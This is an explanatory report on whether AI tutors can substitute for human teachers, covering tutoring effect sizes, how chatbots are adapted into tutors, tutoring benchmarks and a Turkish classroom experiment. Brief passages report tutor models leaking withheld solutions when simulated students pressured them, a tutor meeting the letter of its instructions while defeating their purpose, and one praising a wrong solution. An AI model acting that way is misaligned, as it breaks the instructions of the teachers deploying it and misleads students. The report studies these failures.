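# Can AI tutors substitute for human teachers? The evidence on learning, supervision and teacher-supplied material

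## What does one-to-one tutoring achieve, and how is that measured?

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a student learn through conversation. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which composes a new reply to whatever the student types. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, one of the first AI tutors for schools, in 2023. Researchers have since tested others with students in the United States, Britain, Nigeria and elsewhere. Older computer tutors had been in use for decades, but they could give only hints that people had written in advance.

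Much of the hope for AI tutors comes from research on human ones. Private tuition has long been considered the best kind of teaching, but too expensive for any school system to give everyone. A program that did a tutor's work for a few dollars a year would make it affordable. Whether the program could also replace a teacher is a separate question, because that could mean giving an hour of individual help, running a lesson for a whole class, or doing the entire job. Nearly all the research on tutoring concerns individual help.

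### The tutor's task and the teacher's

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) attributes the large effects of tutoring to the attention a skilled adult gives to one student at a time. Suppose a student rewrites 3(x + 2) = 12 as 3x + 2 = 12 and gets x = 10/3. Someone marking the answer sees only that it is wrong. A tutor sitting beside the student sees that the student didn't multiply the 2 by 3, asks about that line, tries another explanation if the first fails, and picks a next problem that will show whether the student understands. The tutor also notices when the student has stopped working.

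In Chicago high schools, the tutoring provider Saga Education scheduled tutoring into the school day. Two students met one tutor for 50 minutes every school day, in addition to their normal mathematics class. They spent about half the session on gaps from earlier grades and half on what the class was then studying. Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), who ran two randomised trials of the programme, explain in *Not Too Late* that working with only two students reduces the problems teachers find hardest in the classroom, which are keeping order and coping with students at very different levels. Saga could therefore hire mostly recent graduates with no teaching licence, give them about 100 hours of training, and replace them after a year. Schools could not staff ordinary classes this way, because teachers learn much of their craft on the job.

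A program that matches such a tutor has therefore matched a carefully chosen beginner working under easy conditions, and it may still be unable to hold the attention of thirty teenagers. The Chicago students also kept their regular teacher, who taught the course and gave the grades. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb include class discussion, shared projects and lasting relationships with educators among the experiences that students' development depends on. A daily session of algebra practice offers little class discussion or shared project work.

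### How large is a standard deviation?

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how far scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the average. The effect of tutoring is the tutored group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the SD. If tutored students average 53 points, the others average 50 and the SD is 10, the effect is 0.3 SD. That would move a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 62nd. An effect of 0.1 SD would move the same student to the 54th percentile, 1 SD to the 84th, and 2 SD to the 98th.

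An effect of 0.3 SD is large for a school. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) equates effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD with the progress in reading that American children in the upper elementary grades typically make in a school year. But when the students in a study have similar scores, the SD is smaller, so the same gain counts as a larger effect. If the SD in the example above were 6 points, the 3-point gain would be 0.5 SD. Kraft and colleagues think this may inflate the effects found in small trials, which often recruit students of similar attainment.

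### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, published an essay called "The 2 Sigma Problem" (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation). He claimed that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, and he challenged researchers to find something more affordable that came close. The essay became a classic, and Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, called his 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution".

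Bloom's figure came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a public affairs professor at the University of Texas, read both for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. He expected little but found small, well-designed experiments. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils to an ordinary class, a tutor, or "mastery learning", in which a class teacher adds quizzes and corrective feedback until pupils have grasped each unit. Fourth and fifth graders learned probability, and eighth graders learned cartography. After three weeks, the tutored pupils outscored the ordinary class by an average of two SD.

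The tutored pupils also received more than tutoring. Those who scored below 80 percent on a unit quiz (90 percent in Burke's experiment) got corrections and then a new quiz, while pupils in the ordinary class did not. Burke estimated that the feedback and retesting added about an hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning group, which had feedback and retesting but no tutor, scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary class, leaving about 0.9 SD of the tutored pupils' advantage for tutoring itself. Part of that remainder may be due to the special training that Anania and Burke gave their tutors but not their other instructors.

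The choice of test explains much of what remains. Anania and Burke picked topics that were new to their pupils and tested them on exactly what the three weeks had covered. In 1982, two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik published a review in which tutoring effects averaged 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers wrote for their own studies and 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests. The dissertations' 0.9 SD is close to the average for narrow tests. The two-sigma gain did occur, but it was over three weeks, on a narrow test, and with several other factors involved. A school that hires tutors has no reason to expect a similar gain in its state examination results.

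### What later trials found

The most cited modern average comes from *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), which pooled 89 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, usually rounded to 0.3. Effects tended to be largest when the tutors were teachers or paraprofessionals (paid assistants without a teaching licence), sessions took place during school at least three days a week, and the children were young. The average covers more than one-to-one teaching. An earlier version of the review, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020), counts small groups as tutoring and parents and volunteers as tutors. One-to-one tutoring often has larger effects than this mixture, according to *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a research summary from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator,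 though students in groups of two to four can also gain.

Tutoring programmes tend to have smaller measured effects when they serve more students. Across 265 randomised trials, Kraft and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 SD, but results varied so much that the effect of a new programme could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.31 and 1.16 SD. Programmes for fewer than 100 students averaged 0.55 SD. Among American programmes evaluated with standardised tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those serving 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those serving 1,000 or more, though the last figure is based on few trials. Larger programmes tended to give each tutor more students and each student less time. Selective publication of good results may also explain part of the difference, although the evidence on that is mixed.

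Many American schools then tried frequent tutoring, after officials urged them to spend some of their $190 billion in federal pandemic aid on it. Chalkbeat's *The rise, fall — and possible future — of high-dosage tutoring* (2026) reports that Nashville struggled to find and train volunteers, retired teachers and college students, and ended up relying largely on its own staff, who often tutored before or after school. Reading scores there rose by 0.09 SD, with no change in mathematics scores.

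*Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on this period, from a randomised trial with more than 16,000 students in eight American school systems in 2023–24. Students who took part gained between 0.06 and 0.09 SD. They received far less tutoring than Saga's students, between 631 and 2,287 minutes in the year depending on the site, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 in the earlier studies. Gains per minute looked similar across sites and studies, so Bhatt and colleagues attribute the smaller gains mainly to shorter tutoring time. That is plausible, but the number of minutes was not randomised, and sites that delivered more tutoring may have differed in other ways.

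Tutoring is expensive. Saga's programme cost $3,200 to $4,800 per student per year during the Chicago trials, when the city's schools were spending about $17,000 on each pupil. Help in one subject cost between a fifth and just over a quarter as much as the rest of a pupil's schooling. A later version, with four students per tutor, costs an estimated $2,600, according to Social Programs That Work (2024). The programmes that Bhatt and colleagues studied averaged about $2,000 per student in their standard form and $1,200 in a cheaper form. The cheaper form mostly combined larger groups with practice software, though in Greenville, South Carolina, it used software alone. It did no worse than the standard form.

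Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost roughly $15 per student per year in the trial that Oreopoulos and Low ran in Tennessee. At that price, a school might reasonably buy a program whose effect is a fraction of a human tutor's, but good value would not make the program a substitute for the tutor.

### Tutoring software before language models

Most of the software that schools bought before 2023 is computer-assisted learning, meaning programs that choose exercises to suit the student, mark the answers and display prewritten hints. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of such software for mathematics at 0.05 to 0.20 SD in randomised trials, and one recurring reason the effect is not larger is that students use the software too little.

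An intelligent tutoring system goes further and follows the student's working line by line. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who helped to build several, explained in a talk how they work. Experts first solve each problem and list the correct steps and the likely wrong ones. The program compares each step the student enters with that list, offers a hint or a correction, and updates its estimate of what the student can do, which it uses to choose the next task. This works only if someone can foresee the steps. A system can help with an essay on why the sky is blue, because experts can list the points it should contain, but it can help only with the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular. Such a system is expensive to build, though each additional student adds almost nothing to the cost.

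In the same talk, *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) tabulated the results of his 2011 review, which sorted tutors by how closely they respond to a student's work.

| Tutor | Average gain over no tutoring | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Software that responds to final answers | 0.31 SD | 165 |
| Software that responds to each step | 0.76 SD | 28 |
| Software that also discusses the reasoning behind a step | 0.40 SD | 26 |
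| Human tutor | 0.79 SD | 10 |

VanLehn found that human tutors were barely more effective than software that responds to each step of a student's work. Many researchers had assumed that human tutors were far better than any machine, with an effect near the two standard deviations Bloom reported. VanLehn proposed that the benefit of closer interaction levels off once a tutor responds to each step, so being able to discuss everything adds little. If he is right, the free conversation that a language model adds may matter less than its advocates suppose.

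The evidence that step-based software matches human tutors is thin, though. Ten experiments compared the two directly. Students with human tutors scored 0.21 SD higher on average, a gap as large as the whole effect of many school programmes, but only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable. The results also depend on the choice of test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), Kulik and Fletcher's review of 50 evaluations, reports a median gain of 0.66 SD, but the gain depended greatly on whether the evaluators used a locally written test or a standardised one. Comparing VanLehn's 0.76 SD with the 0.05 to 0.20 SD for practice software therefore doesn't show that one kind of program is several times better than the other.

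### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Schools can offer a tutor, but some students will never turn up. Researchers therefore report two different numbers. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the tutor, and it counts the students who ignored the offer. It keeps the comparison fair, since students who choose to use a tutor are often the keener ones and would have pulled ahead anyway. The treatment-on-the-treated effect is an estimate for those who did use it. In the simplest case, where nobody in the comparison group gets the tutor:

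effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share of students who used the tutor

If offering the tool raises scores by 0.10 SD on average and half the students use it, dividing 0.10 by one half gives an effect of 0.20 SD on users. This assumes that the offer did not affect the other students. If the teacher gave those students more attention because half the class was using the tool, and this raised their scores by 0.05 SD, the same average would imply a gain of only 0.15 SD among users.

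In the first Chicago trial, the effect of being offered tutoring was 0.09 SD and the effect on participants was 0.18 SD. The second figure assumes that the offer had no effect on students who didn't take it up. That is fairly safe here, because most of them had enrolled at a different school or had a timetable clash, and an offer they couldn't take up is unlikely to have taught them any mathematics. The assumption is less safe for an AI tutor that half a class uses while the other half sits in the same room with the same teacher. Studies also define "use" differently. Guryan and colleagues counted anyone who attended at least one session, whereas other researchers estimate the effect of using a tool as much as its designers intended.

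Readers comparing trials need to know whether a result is the effect of offering tutoring or the effect on the students who took part. Kraft and colleagues used offer effects wherever they could, because a school district that pays for a programme gets the average effect over everyone offered it. The 0.06 to 0.09 SD that Bhatt and colleagues found is an effect on participants. The effect of the offer was smaller, so the fall from the earlier averages is steeper than it first appears.

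### Testing without the tool

Researchers studying human tutoring rarely had to worry about who was answering the test questions, because students took the test without their tutors. AI makes this a serious concern, because a student can use a chatbot to produce excellent homework without understanding any of it, and the mark then measures the chatbot's performance. Barnard and colleagues conclude from the early studies that students often perform better while they have AI help, but that the improvement does not always carry over to independent work. Learning can therefore be measured only by a test that students take without the AI.

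A good unaided test should also differ somewhat from the lessons in content and come some time after them. Guryan and colleagues gave some of their students an extra mathematics test that the tutors did not know was coming. Participants gained 0.20 SD on it, about as much as on the official test, so the tutors had probably not just drilled the official questions. Across both Chicago trials, participants were 0.28 SD ahead after the first year and still 0.23 SD ahead in eleventh grade, a year or two after the tutoring. A trial that tests students minutes after a single session cannot show whether even a large effect will last.

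### Better than what?

An effect size measures the difference between two groups, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the comparison group spent its time. The two Chicago trials tested the same programme in many of the same schools, yet participants gained 0.18 SD in one and 0.40 SD in the other. In the first, tutoring mostly replaced a second daily hour of algebra. In the second, it usually replaced an elective such as art or physical education. The trials also differed in other ways, and the replaced lessons cannot explain the whole gap, but tutoring can more easily produce a gain in algebra when it replaces an art class than when it replaces more algebra.

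VanLehn used another baseline, "no tutoring", which the abstract of his review defines as "instruction that teaches the same content without tutoring" (quoted in *How good are computers as tutors?*, a 2013 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution). In Tennessee, many of the control students whom Oreopoulos and Low followed were using other practice software, so that trial compared one program with a mixture of teaching and rival programs. In most trials of human tutoring, both groups went to class as usual and the tutor was an extra, so the familiar 0.3 SD largely measures what a tutor adds to a teacher. Anania and Burke, however, took their tutored pupils out of the class altogether.

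Outperforming students who did no extra study is therefore the weakest evidence that an AI tutor can substitute for a teacher, because the extra study time might have produced the gain without any tutor. Outperforming ordinary revision shows that the AI tutor is useful for homework. To show that it can deliver the content of a lesson, researchers must compare it with a taught class. To show that it can replace an hour of individual help, they must compare it with a human tutor who has the same students for the same amount of time. Even then, a result of "no significant difference" needs careful interpretation, because a small experiment can easily miss a gap of 0.2 SD. That is about the lead that human tutors held over the best software in VanLehn's review, and more than most large tutoring programmes achieve in a year.

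## How is a chatbot made into a tutor, and what can it not do that a person can?

Companies train general chatbots to answer questions, so a student who asks one to solve an equation normally gets the solution. *LearnLM* (2024), a Google report on adapting its Gemini models for teaching, describes such systems as tuned to present information rather than to involve the learner in the work, as a human tutor would. To turn a chatbot into a tutor, a developer or teacher can write instructions for it, give it worked solutions, connect it to course files, or train the underlying model further. Many products combine several of these methods.

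Instructions, solutions and files all work by changing the text that the model starts from. Before each reply, the program combines the standing instructions, any course material and the conversation so far into one long document, which the model then continues. The model can draw only on this text and on what it learned in training. If nothing in the text mentions last week's lesson, the model cannot take it into account.

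### Instructions

The simplest AI tutor is a general chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the student writes anything. It counts as a custom-prompted assistant even if its maker also attaches a few course files. ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print them and published an extract in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (2025). The instructions include the line "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM" and tell the model to ask about the student's goals and level, to guide with questions, hints and small steps, and to check after hard parts that the student can restate the idea.

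A teacher can write a prompt like this in minutes and change it the next day. It affects the style of the replies, such as their length, their tone and whether a question comes before an explanation. A programmer can guarantee that an ordinary exercise program won't show the answer before the third attempt, but a prompt only makes some replies more likely than others, and everything the student types also influences them. OpenAI warned that study mode would sometimes make mistakes and behave inconsistently between conversations. Students can also switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation.

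Giving the answer away is also hard to define. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) includes in its definition of a leak the answer itself, the decisive calculation, and a hint so narrow that the student no longer has to construct the key step. Yet the same words may be good teaching later, once the tutor has moved on to showing a full worked solution. A flat ban on answers would leave some students stuck, while a prompt that allows exceptions relies on the model to identify when one applies.

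In *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*, Jon Cardoso-Silva (2026) treats the question-asking, or "Socratic", prompt as only a starting point. He objects that a plain prompt produces the same reply in week 10 as in week 2. The tutor he built for his data science course at the London School of Economics follows the teaching calendar. It adjusts to the skills the class is working on and the stage of the assignment, and it holds back ideas he has not yet introduced. It still sometimes went wrong. In one exchange, without being asked, it justified a choice that the student was supposed to justify.

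### Worked solutions and notes on common errors

A tutor that has the wrong answer will mislead the student, so teachers often put the correct solution into the prompt. This especially helps small, cheap models. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compared several versions of one such model, Qwen3-8B. Its replies to mathematical mistakes were most accurate when it received the correct solution and was told whether the student's answer was right. GPT-5, a much larger model, was more accurate than any of the small ones. For a strong model working on school algebra, the main benefit of the teacher's solution is probably that the tutor will use the method the class has learned.

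Teachers can also add notes on common errors. Experts had to compile similar lists of likely wrong steps for intelligent tutoring systems, but a teacher can write these notes in ordinary sentences and needn't foresee every error.

However, the model may not make much use of the notes. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), five small models tutored simulated students, each played by another language model that had been assigned a misconception in mathematics. Some tutors received the correct diagnosis, some a deliberately wrong one and some none. After the tutoring, the simulated students solved a new problem 76.6 percent of the time when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 80.8 percent when it had the wrong one and 78.5 percent when it had none. Chance could explain these differences. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have recovered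 with any sensible help, which real pupils might not do. The wrong diagnosis was also always of the same broad type as the right one. Diagnosis may still be useful, but a teacher who adds notes on errors should test whether they change the replies.

Giving the tutor the solution also creates a risk that it will reveal it to the student. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found that models given the solution often disclosed it when a simulated student pressured them, despite instructions to withhold it. Simple safeguards reduced the problem.

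### Course files

A term's worth of notes may be too long to include in every prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets round this by looking up only the parts that seem relevant:

1. The program splits the files into passages, often of about a paragraph.
2. It indexes them. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
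3. When a student asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and retrieves the few passages whose numbers are closest.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the chatbot answers from them.

With RAG, the tutor can use the course's own definitions and notation and point the student to the relevant page, if the search finds the right passage. But the search looks for text that resembles the question, and a confused student's question may not resemble the text that would help. A student who asks "why isn't it 14/3?" may need the page on expanding brackets but get the page on fractions. The chatbot will then answer from the wrong page or from its general knowledge, and the reply will sound just as confident. Splitting the course material into passages can also cause problems, for example by separating an exercise from its solution.

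Retrieved material can make a capable model worse. Lee and colleagues asked their five models to identify a student's misconception from a list of 55. Basic retrieval raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Mistral-7B, from 8 to 23 percent, but lowered the accuracy of the strongest, Qwen3.5-9B, from 55 to 46 percent. A more elaborate method, which re-ranked the retrieved items before using them, raised the strongest model to 52 percent, still slightly below its accuracy without retrieval.

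A calculus course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, avoided the search because its website attaches every discussion to a particular paragraph or exercise, which identifies the passage the student is asking about. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, gave that passage to a small model they had also trained on 2,588 questions and answers from earlier students. Five calculus instructors assessed its replies to 150 typical questions. The model scored 75.3 percent for accuracy, and the instructors rated 36 percent of its replies at least as good as the original instructor's answer. Some replies failed because the model misinterpreted what the student wanted to know. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but finding the right passage isn't enough by itself to ensure a good answer.

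### Training a model to teach

Further training changes the model itself. Google's LearnLM team first asked schools and education companies what they wanted from an AI tutor. They found that no single description of good teaching suited every age, subject and culture, so they trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes.

The training had two main stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate example conversations, each opening with a system prompt that described exactly how its tutor behaved. Vague prompts did harm because the model learned to ignore instructions that didn't help it predict the tutor's next message. In the second stage, people rated the model's own replies by how well they followed the prompt. A separate model learned to predict those ratings, and further training pushed the tutor towards replies with high predicted ratings.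 This worked considerably better than imitation, because following a teaching instruction over a long conversation involves distinctions that are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Google mixed both stages into Gemini's normal training so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

To test LearnLM, experienced tutors played students in 2,360 conversations, and other experts compared the transcripts. On average, the experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31 percent on the team's preference scale, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 percent, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13 percent. The last comparison best shows the effect of the training, because LearnLM was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models date from 2024, and Google has since built LearnLM's improvements into Gemini.

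Training makes a model more likely to follow its instructions, but it can't supply details of a particular class's recent lessons. The LearnLM team expected prompts to remain the main way of designing AI tutors. Training a separate model for each product is expensive, and the next general model may soon outperform it.

### One mistake, four tutors

Suppose a pupil has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. She writes 3x − 2 = 12, then 3x = 14, then x = 14/3. The correct answer is 6. Like the student in the earlier example, she forgot to multiply the 2 by 3, but her later steps are correct. She types her working into a chatbot and asks if it is right. The replies that follow are invented, but they fit what developers and researchers have reported.

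A plain chatbot would probably write: "Not quite. The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so you get 3x − 6 = 12. Then 3x = 18 and x = 6." This is accurate and clear, and it finishes the exercise. The pupil might study it as a worked example or just copy the last line and move on, and the chatbot gets no sign of which she did.

A chatbot with a tutoring prompt might write: "Your last two steps are fine. Look at your first line again. What does the 3 multiply?" She then has to find the correction herself. If she replies "just tell me", her request conflicts with the prompt, and the next message may well contain 3x − 6. The tutor might also follow the wording of its instructions but defeat their purpose by asking "What is 3 times 2?", which doesn't reveal the answer but leaves her only a simple multiplication to do.

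The tutor might also have the teacher's solution and notes. In the notes, the teacher writes that many pupils in this class multiply only the first term, and recommends having pupils test an answer before anyone explains the mistake. The tutor might then write: "Put 14/3 back into 3(x − 2). What do you get?" She works out that 14/3 − 2 is 8/3, and that three times 8/3 is 8 instead of 12. She has found for herself that her answer is wrong, using a check that will also work in an exam. A chatbot without the notes could have suggested the same check, but the notes make that more likely and keep the tutoring consistent with the class.

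A human tutor sitting next to her knows more before she asks anything. The tutor has seen her write 3x − 6, hesitate, cross it out and write 3x − 2, and remembers that last week she turned 5(x + 1) into 5x + 1. The mistake is therefore unlikely to be a slip, and she seems to half know the rule but not trust it. So the tutor sets the equation aside and asks her to work out 3(10 − 2). Doing the bracket first gives 24, while her method gives 30 − 2, which is 28. Once she can explain why the second result is too big, the tutor gives her 4(x − 3) = 20 and watches without speaking as she writes the first line. The tutor starts next week's session with another bracket to expand.

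A current chatbot could probably have proposed the same plan if someone had typed in the whole story. The human tutor in this example has better information about the pupil and can make her do one more problem, but doesn't know more than the chatbot about algebra or how to teach it.

### What a custom-prompted assistant lacks

An assistant of this kind mostly responds to questions, and a pupil who mistakenly believes that x = 14/3 has no reason to ask one. Students also tend to ask when they have something to hand in. In Cardoso-Silva's course, 47 students shared their conversations with his chatbot tutor for research. They used it mostly around coursework deadlines, and in most of their messages they asked for guidance on the assignment or for technical help. A human tutor with a weekly appointment also sees the student in weeks when no work is due.

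The assistant also receives only what the student sends. A typed chat leaves out pauses, crossed-out lines and looks of boredom. Newer products now also let students photograph their handwritten work, which is real progress. In *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a test of tutoring skill from the company Scale AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57 percent on text-only questions and 55 percent on questions with images, many of them of students' work. Voice modes let a student think aloud, which restores some of the hesitation that typing removes. But the student still decides when to take a photograph or start talking, and many AI tutors rely on typing. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the AI tutors typed while the human tutors taught by live video.

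Memory has also improved. A basic assistant may start every conversation from nothing, so it has no record that a student made the same mistake last week. ChatGPT's study mode can use earlier chats to judge a student's level. *ChatGPT Edu study mode now available*, a notice from California State University, Northridge, says this happens only if the student has memory switched on. Earlier chats also don't include paper homework, or the same mistake made in front of the teacher in a lesson, unless someone supplies that information.

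The assistant can't make students do the work, and this limit has changed less than the others. A student can close the window or open another chatbot that will give the answer. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in a product that its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes as designed to help them learn and think critically. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October, announced flashcards and quizzes, which give willing students more to do but which students can still ignore.

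Google's LearnLM team argues in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) that Socratic questioning works partly because of the trust and respect between student and teacher. The team says students see working with an AI as more transactional, so they may be less willing to struggle and quicker to look for a shortcut. It also lists advantages of an AI tutor, including that it is always available, is patient and doesn't make students feel judged. The team did not test its argument about Socratic questioning with an experiment, but Google sells AI tutoring and would benefit if the opposite were true.

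### How models score on tests of tutoring

TutorBench is a test with 1,490 examples in six subjects, including physics, biology and calculus, at American high-school level. A model has to adapt an explanation to a student's confusion, give feedback on work, or offer a hint. Subject experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each example, and another language model applies them. Important criteria are worth 5 points and others 1. A model loses 5 points for a serious fault, such as giving the answer when the student asked for a hint.

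The penalty has a large effect. Suppose the criteria for a hint on 3(x − 2) = 12 give 5 points for directing the pupil to her first line, 1 for a guiding question and 1 for an encouraging tone. A reply that does all of this scores 7 out of 7. If it also ends with "so x = 6", it scores 2 out of 7, or 29 percent.

In the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 55.7 percent, followed by GPT-5 with 55.3 percent. Across the models, the average was 54 percent for hints, 52 percent for feedback and 47 percent for adapting an explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were better than the others at hints but behind overall. By late November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led *TutorBench*, Scale Labs' public table of results, with 68.6 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro was second with 56.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had 53.7 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 53.0 percent, less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table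 did not yet include the models that the leading companies released that autumn. Apart from Muse Spark's, the scores had barely changed in a year when models improved rapidly in other abilities.

These figures understate how well the models would do in everyday tutoring. Scale AI kept an example only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50 percent on it, so the test consists of cases that were hard for models at the time.

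Chatbots seem to be better at finding mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic grader to score AI tutors' replies to students who had made errors in mathematics. The table gives the percentage for each skill.

| Model | Recognising a mistake | Locating it | Giving guidance | Making the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 78 | 90 | 63.5 |
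| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98 | 75.5 | 90 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 77.5 | 90.5 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 46.5 |

The near-perfect results for recognising a mistake mean little because, as Lee and colleagues point out, every conversation in this dataset contains a wrong answer, so a tutor that objected to everything would score 100 percent. A fair test has to include correct work too. Google's team used one from Khan Academy, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro accurately judged 93 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. The small models that Lee and colleagues tested rejected many correct answers. When they were given the whole conversation instead of just the last message, the share of correct answers they accepted fell from 44 to 20 percent.

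Models have often been too quick to explain. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested three models on 75 situations from an intelligent tutoring system and found that GPT-4o, now an old model, followed instructions reliably but gave feedback that was too direct. *MathTutorBench* (2025) reports that problem-solving and teaching skills partly trade off, and that performance drops as conversations get longer. If that still holds, a test of single replies will overstate how well a tutor performs over an hour of use.

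Newer tests are starting to cover the parts of tutoring that depend on the individual student. *DeepTutor* (2026) includes a separate test, also named TutorBench, in which each imaginary learner has a record of topics known well, partly or not at all. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) covers students who refuse to work, get upset or stop paying attention. It turns 300 published case studies into 923 short dialogues, and a model's reply passes if it uses at least one approach that worked for the student in the original case. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 54.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better at choosing what to say next (67 percent) than at planning support over several weeks (43 percent). A sensible reply can fail if the teacher in the case study never tried that approach. But all eleven models showed the weakness in long-term planning, which regular human tutors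 have to do a good deal of.

### What ratings of messages cannot show

A tutor's rating depends on what the rater counts as success. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 simulated dialogues in different ways. The tutors succeeded 42 percent of the time when the student's final answer had to match the correct one exactly, and 81 percent of the time when a language model judged whether the student had understood. People who read a sample of the dialogues mostly agreed with the language model. Changing the tutor or the teaching strategy made far less difference than changing the scoring method.

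A related problem is that TutorBench can penalise tutors for asking questions, even when they are designed to do so. ChatGPT's study mode scored 47 percent, eight points below GPT-5 without it. Srinivasa and colleagues explain that study mode often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question to the student. Because the test scores a single reply, it marked everything the tutor had saved for later as missing. Study mode also had other weaknesses. Its complete answers were less detailed, and it once praised a wrong solution.

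Raters also disagree with the people in the conversation. In Google's 2025 comparison, teachers who played students found Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One teacher wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good as tutoring. The experts may well be right, but the teachers already knew how to learn and nobody took a test afterwards, so the transcripts can't show whether students would learn more from Gemini.

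What the pupil with the brackets can do on Friday depends on the work she does after reading the chatbot's message, and an expert's rating of the message doesn't include that work. An expert would give a high mark to the message that told her to put 14/3 back into the equation. She might do it and see her mistake, or she might ask a different chatbot instead. The plain chatbot's full solution would get a low mark, yet a pupil who read it carefully and then tried another problem could learn from it.

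Good coursework is also weak evidence of learning. Cardoso-Silva noticed that his students submitted especially strong work in the year they had his tutor, but he does not know whether they learned more or whether he had built "a fancy checklist". *MathTutorBench* states that it is not a substitute for studies of learning, and Google's team likewise left open whether better teaching behaviour leads to better results for students. Northcutt and colleagues did test students before and after tutoring, but they reported those gains separately from the experts' ratings and from the teaching habits they counted in the transcripts.

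## Do students still know more once the AI's help is taken away?

In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school practised mathematics, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then sat exams without it. Students with a plain chatbot did much better in practice than students without AI, but worse in the exams. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported these results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Researchers still compare their own results with the study's.

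### The Turkish experiment

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15 percent of the term's mathematics. The teacher began each session by reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

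The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some students had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot, whose system prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. A third group had a custom-prompted assistant built on the same model. Its prompt also included the teachers' solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The school had placed students in their ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

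The table shows average marks out of 100, calculated by adding each tool's estimated effect to the average of the group without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Assistant with teachers' hints | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent but lowered exam marks by 17 percent, or about 0.2 SD. The assistant with hints raised practice marks by 127 percent and left exam marks unchanged. The margin of error on that exam result runs from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD, so the experiment probably did not miss a benefit as large as that of a typical human tutoring programme.

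### How copying lowers exam marks

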